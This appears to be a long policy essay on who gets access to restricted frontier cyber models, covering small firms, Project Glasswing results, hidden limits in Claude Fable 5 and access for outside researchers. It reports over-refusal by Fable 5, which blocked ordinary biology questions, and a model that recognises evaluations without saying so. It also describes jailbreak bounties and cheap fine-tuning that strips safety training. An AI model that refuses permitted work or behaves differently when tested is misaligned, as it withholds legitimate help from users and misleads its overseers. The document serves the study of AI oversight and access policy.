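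The argument for refusing her is serious. Some brokers would pay well for a working exploit for a library on millions of phones. An American company might find it slow and expensive to pursue her through a Kenyan court, so knowing her name would protect it less than knowing the name of someone in California. Her 40 reports also don't prove that she has never sold a flaw.

The difficulty with foreign courts would apply equally to a company in Nairobi, though, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic limits its higher tier to American companies. She also has alternatives. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports tests by the evaluation company Vals in which models tried to break into simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol, with Daybreak access, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt cost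 $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The restricted model was better, especially on the harder of the two networks, where it achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek achieved 21. But a criminal with her skills could manage without it, so refusing her would prevent much less harm than the value of the exploit suggests.

A developer could give her 90 days to work on this one library in an isolated environment, after verifying her passport and privately confirming that the 15 credits are hers. It could also make her approval conditional on letting it send the details of the flaw to the maintainers if she had not reported it within two weeks of completing the exploit. She could still sell the exploit during those two weeks, but a buyer would pay much less for it knowing that a fix was coming.

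## Small firms: cost, security requirements and competition

A researcher who registers a company to apply for a higher tier takes on the problems of a small firm. She has to pay for the model and for the security controls the developer requires, and larger competitors may have had the same model for months. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is the best case for studying these problems because it started with some of the world's largest companies, and figures on what they did with their access are now available.

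### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic itself, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part, for a total of about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the research preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

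In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A small firm could reach that scale only if its software is built into other people's products. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number.

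### The case for admitting large organisations first

A flaw in Windows or a Cisco router endangers everyone who uses it, and one patch from the manufacturer can protect them all. Reviewing a program costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. A developer with scarce chips and a head start of a few months therefore does the most good by starting with the most widely used software, much of which is made by large companies. These companies also have staff to check the findings and repair the code.

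A short list of members is also easier to secure. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of an attacker taking over one of its accounts. With 50 members, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 40%. With 200 it is 87%, and with 200,000 the developer should expect 2,000 takeovers a year. This treats a bank with hundreds of users as no riskier than a firm with four, which understates the bank's relative risk. Anthropic's staff can also phone the security chiefs of 50 members when something looks wrong, which they could not do with 200,000 members.

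In April, when Anthropic had no adequate filters for the model, these were strong reasons to keep the list short. They are weaker reasons for filling it with large companies, because the software that most people depend on doesn't always come from the companies with the most revenue. Anthropic's own examples include a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs and maintained largely by volunteers, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls.

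### What the results show

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

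Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. Only 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical, so the model had overstated the severity of more than a quarter of the flaws assessed. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the partners' 10,000 findings.

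The best independent evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses public records to compare the flaws disclosed by Glasswing's launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with those disclosed by 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The study covers the six months before the launch and the six months after. Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. The average firm with access went from publishing about four flaws a month found by its own staff to publishing 32. Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws that an outside reporting scheme sent them.

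The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but Mosk found no change in the number exploited. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share halves even though nobody is safer. The fall was concentrated in flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor disclosed them, which fits Mosk's suggestion that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did but doesn't prove it.

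Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they work under different disclosure laws and lacked access to all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, up to the end of May, when some of those companies may have been about to join. This comparison found a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%. Both comparisons are between firms with access and firms without it, so neither can show how many flaws people would have fixed if Anthropic had spread the same credits over more organisations, or smaller ones. Anthropic did not compare these ways of distributing credits, and the Glasswing firms Mosk studied all belonged to the original select group.

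Anthropic's progress report hints that more flaws may get fixed when a program's maintainers have a good tool than when outsiders with a better one send them reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In about the same period, businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the second includes flaws of any severity and many of the open-source reports were only weeks old. But Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to the businesses fixing their own code, while the volunteer maintainers were working through reports from outside.

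### What early access is worth to a competitor

The law firm Fenwick argues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) that delaying a model's release for everyone changes competition very little, because all the companies wait together. A company gains an advantage when it gets access early and its competitors can't.

Glasswing created that situation in the security business. Its launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. A small testing firm outside the programme couldn't apply for a Mythos model until October. In seven months a company can redesign a product around a new model, train its staff and tell its customers that it has something others lack. Approval can also help a firm attract customers. They often can't judge a tester's skill, so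 some will treat a developer's approval as evidence of it. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported one security company's acceptance into Anthropic's verification programme as news in itself.

Mosk's study offers some evidence of what happened to outsiders. About 7,200 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms had received credit for at least one flaw published in 2024, and many of them live on bug bounties. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Total outside reports to Glasswing firms rose, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Early access for large firms therefore moved established researchers away from the customers they knew best, but it did not destroy the market for independent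 work.

### The routes meant for smaller organisations

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, was the launch partner closest to small teams. Its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, promised that maintainers would get the tools free. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) argued that such tools must not go only to "the few with the cash and the headcount". Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

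The donations were arguably more useful than the credits, dollar for dollar, because credits pay for finding flaws and there are too few people to fix them. But the donations were small, at $4 million. Based on its findings by May, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, so the donations come to about $1,000 per flaw, enough to pay a skilled engineer for perhaps a day or two. None of this helps a small company that sells closed software.

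The first recipients of the $10 million in credits that OpenAI announced in April were specialist companies. Socket and Semgrep check the components that software is built from, and Calif and Trail of Bits search for flaws. OpenAI wanted further applicants to have a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical systems. This is a sensible way to spend a small fund, but it favours established firms.

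On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed a much larger sum, $1 billion, to subsidised access, training and technical support, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Such organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

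The $1 billion OpenAI is putting behind Daybreak is credit for its own products, which it wants defenders to use within six months, or about $5.5 million a day (Help Net Security, *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, 2026). A town waterworks with one IT employee can't use much of it, however generous the price, because that employee still has to test every patch on pumps that must keep running. OpenAI is pairing access with training in a pilot run with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of American public organisations, but it did not announce how many would take part at first. The subsidy may also leave small organisations dependent on a tool they can't afford once the credits end.

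Small commercial security firms are barely mentioned in OpenAI's invitation, which covers governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits, maintainers and "supporting organizations". It is unclear whether a firm that tests software for clinics would count as a supporting organization.

The last route is through other companies' products. OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* names Cisco and Okta among the companies involved. Anthropic made a similar announcement in August. A customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, and a product with one narrow function is surely harder to misuse.

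### Protection and access

A dental practice that installs a Windows update is protected by Microsoft's access to Mythos Preview and doesn't need its own. Most small businesses are in this position, and for them the argument for starting with large suppliers is good. The protection improved in May. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms that month so that partners could tell outside companies, governments and the public about the threats they found.

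A ten-person company that makes the dentist's booking software gets patches for its operating system and database from Glasswing members, but nobody at Microsoft is looking for flaws in the booking software. The company needs its own code examined, which a scanning product can do if the company can afford one. In August, Claude Security was available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. The company also has to let the vendor see where its software is weak.

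A firm that sells security testing needs more than a good scanner, because its clients pay it to trace a suspected weakness through several systems and prove that the weakness matters. If it can do this only by buying finished results from a larger security company, it becomes that company's reseller. Programmes that count "defenders reached" should therefore report separately how many organisations can direct the model themselves, how many can have their own code scanned, and how many only benefit from patches.

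### Why fixed requirements weigh on size

The price of using the model is not the main obstacle. At the listed rates, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* product page repeats, a code review that takes in 100 million tokens and produces 10 million costs

100 × $25 + 10 × $125 = $3,750

At $3,750 each, weekly reviews would cost $195,000 a year, which many small firms couldn't pay. But a company with less code needs fewer tokens, and a testing firm can bill the client for the review. The $100 million in credits would cover about 26,700 reviews at that price, or 533 for each of the first 50 organisations if they shared the money equally. The saving is trivial for Apple or Google, but a small firm might not use the model at all without the same credits.

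Security requirements are different because much of their cost is the same for every firm. Suppose that meeting them takes $60,000 a year for an audit, legal advice and part of somebody's salary. That is 6% of revenue for a firm with $1 million in revenue, and 0.0006% for one with $10 billion. If the small firm would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit, the requirements take 60% of that profit. The large company would spend more because it has more computers to manage, but even $6 million would be only 0.06% of its revenue.

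Anthropic currently requires a company that wants Red Team Access for its own in-house testers to prove that it has a security programme. It accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current certificate from one of two recognised security audits (ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II), or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead point to a legal security obligation in their sector. A listed company has already written its annual report, so it pays nothing extra for proof. The makers of the booking software would have to buy an audit, or pay bounties for a year before applying.

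The controls themselves are easier to justify. Phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic all make an account harder to steal or less useful to a thief, who can do as much with a small firm's account as with a bank's. Some of these controls cost a firm with four laptops very little. The main burden on small firms is the cost of proving that they have the controls.

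### When the developer is also a competitor

Anthropic decides who may use its strongest cyber models and also sells Claude Security, so a start-up with a rival scanner has to ask a competitor for the model it needs. Claude Security began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August, with partners' products to follow. Small firms in the verification programme could use only Opus and Sonnet models until October. There was a safety reason for the staggered access, since Claude Security returns findings without exposing the model, but it also gave Anthropic's product an advantage over the small firms' products for more than six weeks.

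A firm that wants to build on the model must also get separate approval from Anthropic for each product or service, and explain what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Reviewers need these facts to judge the risk, but Anthropic's sales team would also find them useful.

The developer may also want to protect its partners. AFV's *Se l’accesso alla IA è una questione tra colossi privati* (2026), an opinion piece on an Italian website, notes that four of the 14 organisations it counts as early recipients are investors in Anthropic: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. AFV calculates that the 14 have an average revenue of about $122 billion, and concedes that the choice looks like an attempt to defend critical infrastructure. Any sensible list of companies whose software the world depends on would include all four investors. Google and Microsoft also develop AI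 models that compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic does give some rivals access.

Anthropic could hardly refuse these rivals, though. A small scanner company lacks their influence, and if Anthropic turned it down, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was poor security or a wish to avoid competition. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has refused a firm to protect its own business. But the conflict of interest still exists, and it also hurts honest AI developers, because they can't show that an unpopular refusal was made on the merits.

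### Four remedies

Equal terms would require the developer to offer qualified outside firms the same models, on the same date and at the same price, as its own product team and partners. Telecoms regulators have imposed similar duties on companies that own a network and also sell services over it. An equal-terms rule addresses the conflict of interest most directly. In August, it would have kept Mythos 5 out of Claude Security until outside products could use the model under the same restrictions, so some customers would have waited longer for a useful tool. The rule would not reduce fixed costs, and a $60,000 requirement would still be 6% of a small firm's revenue.

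A shared secure facility would lower those costs. If it cost $600,000 a year to run and 40 firms used it equally, each would pay $15,000, or 1.5% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million. A trade body or university could run it, much as MS-ISAC provides shared services to public organisations. However, keeping details of hundreds of clients' unrepaired flaws in one place would be dangerous, and some clients would forbid their testers to bring code there. A large security vendor also must not own the facility, because the small firms would then be working on a competitor's premises.

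The proof of security required could also vary with a firm's size. The controls themselves should stay the same, because criminals can register small companies. A firm with four users could show a reviewer its device settings on a video call, while a bank with 10,000 machines would need an audit because no reviewer could inspect that many. Anthropic already accepts proof other than an audit from testing firms, and it could do the same for the makers of the booking software.

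Finally, a developer could reserve places for small firms. If Anthropic had kept 30 of the 150 places in June for firms with fewer than 50 employees, and given each enough credit for 25 reviews, the credits would have cost $2.8 million at the listed rates. That is less than 3% of the $100 million it had promised. Large firms might create small subsidiaries to claim the places, so the employee limit would have to apply to the whole corporate group. If more firms qualified than there were places, Anthropic could draw lots. It could then compare the firms that got places with those that didn't to find out how many flaws small firms fix when they have access, which nobody currently knows.

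### A four-person security firm

A hypothetical firm of four security testers in Ohio has been in business for three years. It earns $1 million a year from 25 clients, mostly clinics and credit unions, and has one recent CVE credit in its own name. It also sells a scanner that competes with Claude Security. The firm wants to use a Mythos model to test its clients' systems and improve the scanner.

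The credit lets the firm apply for Red Team Access as a testing firm without an audit certificate. It must attest to the controls, including background checks on all four people. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that while it waits for a decision. Approval would cover only work on the firm's own systems. To test a clinic's systems, it needs a second approval for a managed service. That approval takes about a week, and the clinic may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. One review for each client would cost the firm $93,750 a year in total. The average client pays $40,000, so the firm would have to raise its prices by about 9% to cover the reviews.

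The scanner is more difficult. Anthropic accepts applications for products that use the model within narrow limits, but only with Defense Access. The firm would also have to describe its design to a competitor, and it couldn't apply at all if it wanted to let customers question the model about the results.

There is a serious case against giving this firm the higher tier. In a company of four, the person who attests to the security controls is also subject to them. Nobody works nights or weekends, so a thief could use a stolen account from Friday evening until Monday morning. The firm also holds passwords and network plans for 25 clients, and an intruder who took over one laptop might get both these and access to a model that is very good at using them. If the firm ran short of money, its owners might sell it to a buyer Anthropic would not have approved.

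Specific measures could address most of these risks. The firm could use the model only during hours it had booked, for a client who had confirmed the test in advance, and the account could lock itself at other times. A bank would find booked hours intolerable, but four people with 25 clients already plan their weeks that way. The firm could also keep client passwords on a machine that the model can't reach, and its approval could lapse when it changed owners. The firm should be able to submit the scanner's design to reviewers who don't work on Claude Security and may not share it with those who do. The scanner should get the same model, under the same limits, as Anthropic's own product.

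## Research independence when the developer controls access

A security firm that applies for a restricted model wants to use it on other people's software. A researcher may want to study the model itself, and then the company deciding on her application also makes the product she might criticise. Her research is independent of that company if four conditions hold:

- She chooses the question, including questions the developer would prefer nobody asked.
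- She chooses the method, within the limits that safety requires.
- She is free to publish. The developer may ask for a short delay to repair a dangerous flaw, but it can't edit or veto her results.
- Her access does not depend on her findings, so she won't lose it for reporting something embarrassing.

A researcher's independence from the developer has little to do with whether she has an employer. If a developer hires an institute with a $50 million budget to test a model before release, but picks the risks to test, allows two weeks and must approve the report, the institute controls very little of its research. It probably also hopes to be hired again. A person with no employer and an ordinary subscription can choose her own question and post the answer the same evening, without anyone at the company reading her draft. She has fewer methods, because she can only send prompts to the public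 version.

Many arrangements meet only some of the conditions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a prompt that would defeat all its biology safeguards. Participants could search however they liked, but they couldn't write about the results because they had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts and findings.

METR, one of the evaluators OpenAI signed up in November, had more freedom when it examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, explained the differences, and recommended reading the original. METR could therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion,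 although it still relied on non-public material that Anthropic provided.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic interfered with researchers' methods without telling them when. Announcing the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic said classifiers would stop the model from answering in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

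Anthropic described a fourth restriction in the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety and capabilities, but did not mention it in the announcement. Anthropic soon replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The restriction applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (which feed data to a model in the first stage of its training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of those chips.

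Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model received it. It could also add a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. A third option was fine-tuning, a small amount of further training that changes how the model behaves. The user would not see these changes. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The original wording ruled out a secret switch to a weaker model, although some news reports described one.

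Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several of their posts in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work on open models at the nonprofit AI2, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. In another post, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user.

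Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Howard proposed that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier development, while everyone else could. He thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a competitor could use the model to overtake the leader. His proposal would at least spread the benefit.

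Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's apology and explanation. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand probing. A hidden one could cover fewer requests and produce very few false positives, which let Anthropic release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". Goldman reports that it also warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Users had little time to try the new arrangement before the government order of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend the model.

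Anthropic kept the restriction. Its revised *System Card* (2026) gives the same three examples as before. It also gives a safety reason, that Anthropic might otherwise speed up developers who lack adequate safeguards, and notes that Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. Anthropic gave Quiroz-Gutierrez an additional national security reason, that Claude should not help adversaries optimise their own chips.

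These reasons would justify different rules. A rule based on safety would apply to a careless American developer, while one based on national security would target foreign adversaries. A ban on competitors would cover even a careful company if it sold a rival model. Anthropic instead restricts a subject of research, so the limit can also apply to a professor who studies how training works and doesn't plan to sell anything.

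### The case for the limit

If a model does speed up AI development, selling it without limits gives part of the developer's lead to every customer, including any who would release an equally capable model with no filters. Careful vetting of people who want to write exploits would then achieve little, since they could soon get the same help elsewhere. A contract won't prevent this because, as Anthropic points out, some developers are more willing than others to break its terms, and these are surely the ones a safety-minded company would least like to help. Hiding the limit helps against such customers, because someone who never sees a refusal doesn't know when to reword the request or change accounts. The restricted work is also narrow, since few academics design chips or build systems that train a model on thousands of them.

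The weak point is how much Fable 5 would help a competitor. In the same document, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers and engineers. The company had also seen no lasting doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. If the model did not double the pace at Anthropic, which has plenty of chips and expert staff, it would probably not transform a competitor's progress. A smaller effect could still matter, particularly if many developers benefited. Anthropic admits it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

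The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that critics suggested Anthropic may want to keep its models from helping competitors. The company could easily have both this commercial motive and its stated one. How it treats people who study AI without building a rival product is better evidence of its motives than its statements are, because refusing them access does little to protect its sales.

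### Concealment, restriction and the missing route

The complaints about Fable 5 need different remedies. Anthropic dealt with the concealment in about a day but kept the restriction, and it has not announced a way for AI researchers to get access.

Concealment did the most damage to research because it undermines measurement. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Readers can interpret the gap because Anthropic also reports that safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, which Opus 4.8 then finished. If Fable 5 had quietly given weaker answers in those attempts, an outside tester would have published 84.3% as the model's own ability. In early prototypes of the hidden limits, the model's reasoning failed repeatedly, and a researcher who didn't know the cause would have reported a defect in the model.

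A developer can keep its detection methods secret and still tell users that it has limited an answer. This disclosure gives attackers some information, but researchers need it to interpret their results. A general warning in a system card is not enough, because researchers can't tell which of their results it applies to.

A visible restriction is easier for researchers to accept than a hidden one. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert writes that he can now test whether Fable 5 is restricting his work, and that he lost more trust over the "silent manipulation" than he would have over a restriction. But a visible restriction can still block too much. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that filters were catching its work on running models efficiently, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. A reader of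 Lambert's newsletter reported that the classifier had flagged a question about an obscure machine-learning paper from 2012.

Biologists had more trouble, though the evidence comes from individual reports. In Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*, Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said Fable 5 refused everything he asked, even "hello". He suspected his earlier conversations about biology were the cause, but nobody confirmed this. Another user posted a screenshot of the model refusing to discuss mitochondria. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally.

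These reports don't show how many biologists lost useful work, but Anthropic later confirmed that the model had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company chose this over delaying the whole release by weeks or months. An updated classifier reduced biology interruptions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. At launch, Anthropic had reported that safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average across all users doesn't show how often virologists were interrupted.

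By September, Anthropic had verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and had enrolled its first life scientists with the newer Mythos 5.1. The life sciences programme leaves the other safeguards in place, and neither programme is meant for people who study AI. In June, Lambert had asked for a programme that would give academics, nonprofit staff and similar researchers the model without the safeguards, and he saw no reason to refuse them. That goes too far, because a doctoral student can join a competitor next year and take what she has learned with her. But Anthropic could approve a defined project, as it does for some cyber work, and require the researcher to publish the results.

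To make distillation harder, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts using Fable 5.1 from editing earlier turns of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. Researchers might need to make such edits to study how a model reacts when its previous answers change. Anthropic exempted existing accounts for the time being, so established researchers could keep using this method while newcomers could not.

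### What different studies need

The right kind of access depends on the study, and many studies need only an ordinary account.

| Aim of the study | Access needed | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the accuracy or bias of answers | Ordinary queries, in large enough numbers | The sample is too small |
| Measure a dangerous ability | A version with fewer safeguards | The test measures the filter or the fallback model |
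| Find out whether customers can train safety away | Fine-tuning | The researcher can't try what an attacker would do |
| Detect reasoning that the model doesn't write down | Internal states | The answers contain no sign of it |
| Repeat an earlier result | A stable version | The model may have changed or disappeared |

Bucknall and Trager's interviews with researchers, described earlier, support most of these distinctions. Their proposed research API would also show the probability a model gives to each possible next word, so researchers could detect small changes that don't show up in the finished text.

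Some research depends on fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They could not have discovered this by prompting the standard model.

A model's internal states matter more as models learn to recognise tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that it did not always mention this in its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Outsiders who can read only the text Mythos 5 produces can't check how often it recognises a test, so they must rely on Anthropic's figure.

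Researchers also need some assurance that a model will remain available until they finish their work. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After protests, it kept Codex available to researchers. A stable version needn't be open to the public and could run slowly on a few chips, but someone would still have to pay for it.

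*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models* (January 2026) groups the access that outside evaluators need into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, and they know very little about how the developer built the model. AL2 gives them partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. AL3 gives them full access to the internals and comprehensive information. The proposal treats testing time as a separate part of access, since an evaluator with full technical access may still miss a danger if she has only a few days.

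The main argument for the higher access levels is that poor access produces false reassurance. If evaluators fail to get a dangerous result from a model, they may have lacked the time or tools to do so. But the levels describe what evaluators can examine, not what they may publish. An institute with AL3 access may learn more than anyone else but be unable to warn people because of a confidentiality agreement.

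### Can small evaluators keep a model secure?

Deeper access creates new ways to steal a model, so developers reasonably ask about an evaluator's security. How hard it is to provide adequate security depends mainly on whether the model leaves the developer's servers. If an evaluator holds a copy of the weights, foreign intelligence services may try to steal it. A three-person group can't defend itself against them, and most universities probably can't either.

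Most studies don't require a copy of the model. The developer can let evaluators fine-tune a model or read its internal states through an API, or invite them to work on its own machines. Evaluators still have to protect their accounts and any dangerous findings, but a small group can do this with hardware keys, dedicated laptops and a short list of people with access. If three evaluators work at the developer's offices for 20 days and each spend $300 a day on travel and lodging, they need $18,000, which a modest grant could cover. A secure computing centre of their own might cost millions.

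A developer can more easily monitor research done on its own machines. It may see a researcher's question before she has an answer, and could change the model's behaviour before she publishes. Even ordinary users of Fable 5 faced some of this exposure at launch, when Anthropic required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety purposes and to log every time an employee looked at it. For research accounts, a developer could also let only its misuse investigators open the records and give the researcher a copy of the access log afterwards. A facility that no developer owns would protect her better, but it would need an operator.

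### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains some of the most specific promises about outside evaluators. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter covers models that could pose very large-scale risks.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, protect information properly, and agree not to disclose commercial secrets.

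After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get the models' written reasoning where it exists. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

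A small evaluator can meet these conditions, because the code sets no minimum size and doesn't require a university affiliation. But qualifying doesn't entitle an evaluator to be selected, and a developer could argue that two large institutes are an adequate number. The code doesn't require developers to give reasons for refusing an evaluator, and it offers no appeal. Its help for small companies is for developers, not evaluators. Developers could show whether small groups have a real chance by publishing how many applied and how many were accepted.

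The system card for Fable 5 shows how much access still depends on the developer's choice. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in outside evaluators for others, giving them versions of the model with and without safety training. Their results contributed to the decision to launch. A researcher who subscribed on launch day got a filtered model and, for about a day, had no way of knowing when Anthropic was weakening its answers.

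### Safe harbours

A safe harbour deals with the narrower problem that testing a model for harmful behaviour often breaks its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) is the best-known proposal for one. Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author, had lost several Midjourney accounts while testing whether the image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

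Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make a legal promise not to sue researchers and a separate technical promise not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher who tries 500 ways to get bomb-making instructions looks much like someone who wants to make a bomb. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, and that people who lost their accounts should be able to appeal.

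Developers have since accepted part of this. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the limits were vague. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. The European code's ban on retaliation is broader than most company promises because it covers publication as well as testing, but it protects only the evaluators a developer has admitted.

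In 2024, researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks so that they could test AI systems. The Office declined, largely because the obstacles they described, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from that law. An exemption would have given researchers legal protection but left the companies in control of access. Similarly, in the Fable 5 dispute, a safe harbour would not have helped an AI researcher who received answers that Anthropic had weakened, because Anthropic had not sued her or closed her account.

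### An application from a critic

A hypothetical researcher has no employer and lives on small grants. In March she showed that a developer had miscounted refusals in a published safety test, which made its model look twice as safe as it was. Newspapers covered her finding, and the developer issued a correction. In November she asks the developer for access to a version of its new model with fewer safeguards so she can repeat the test.

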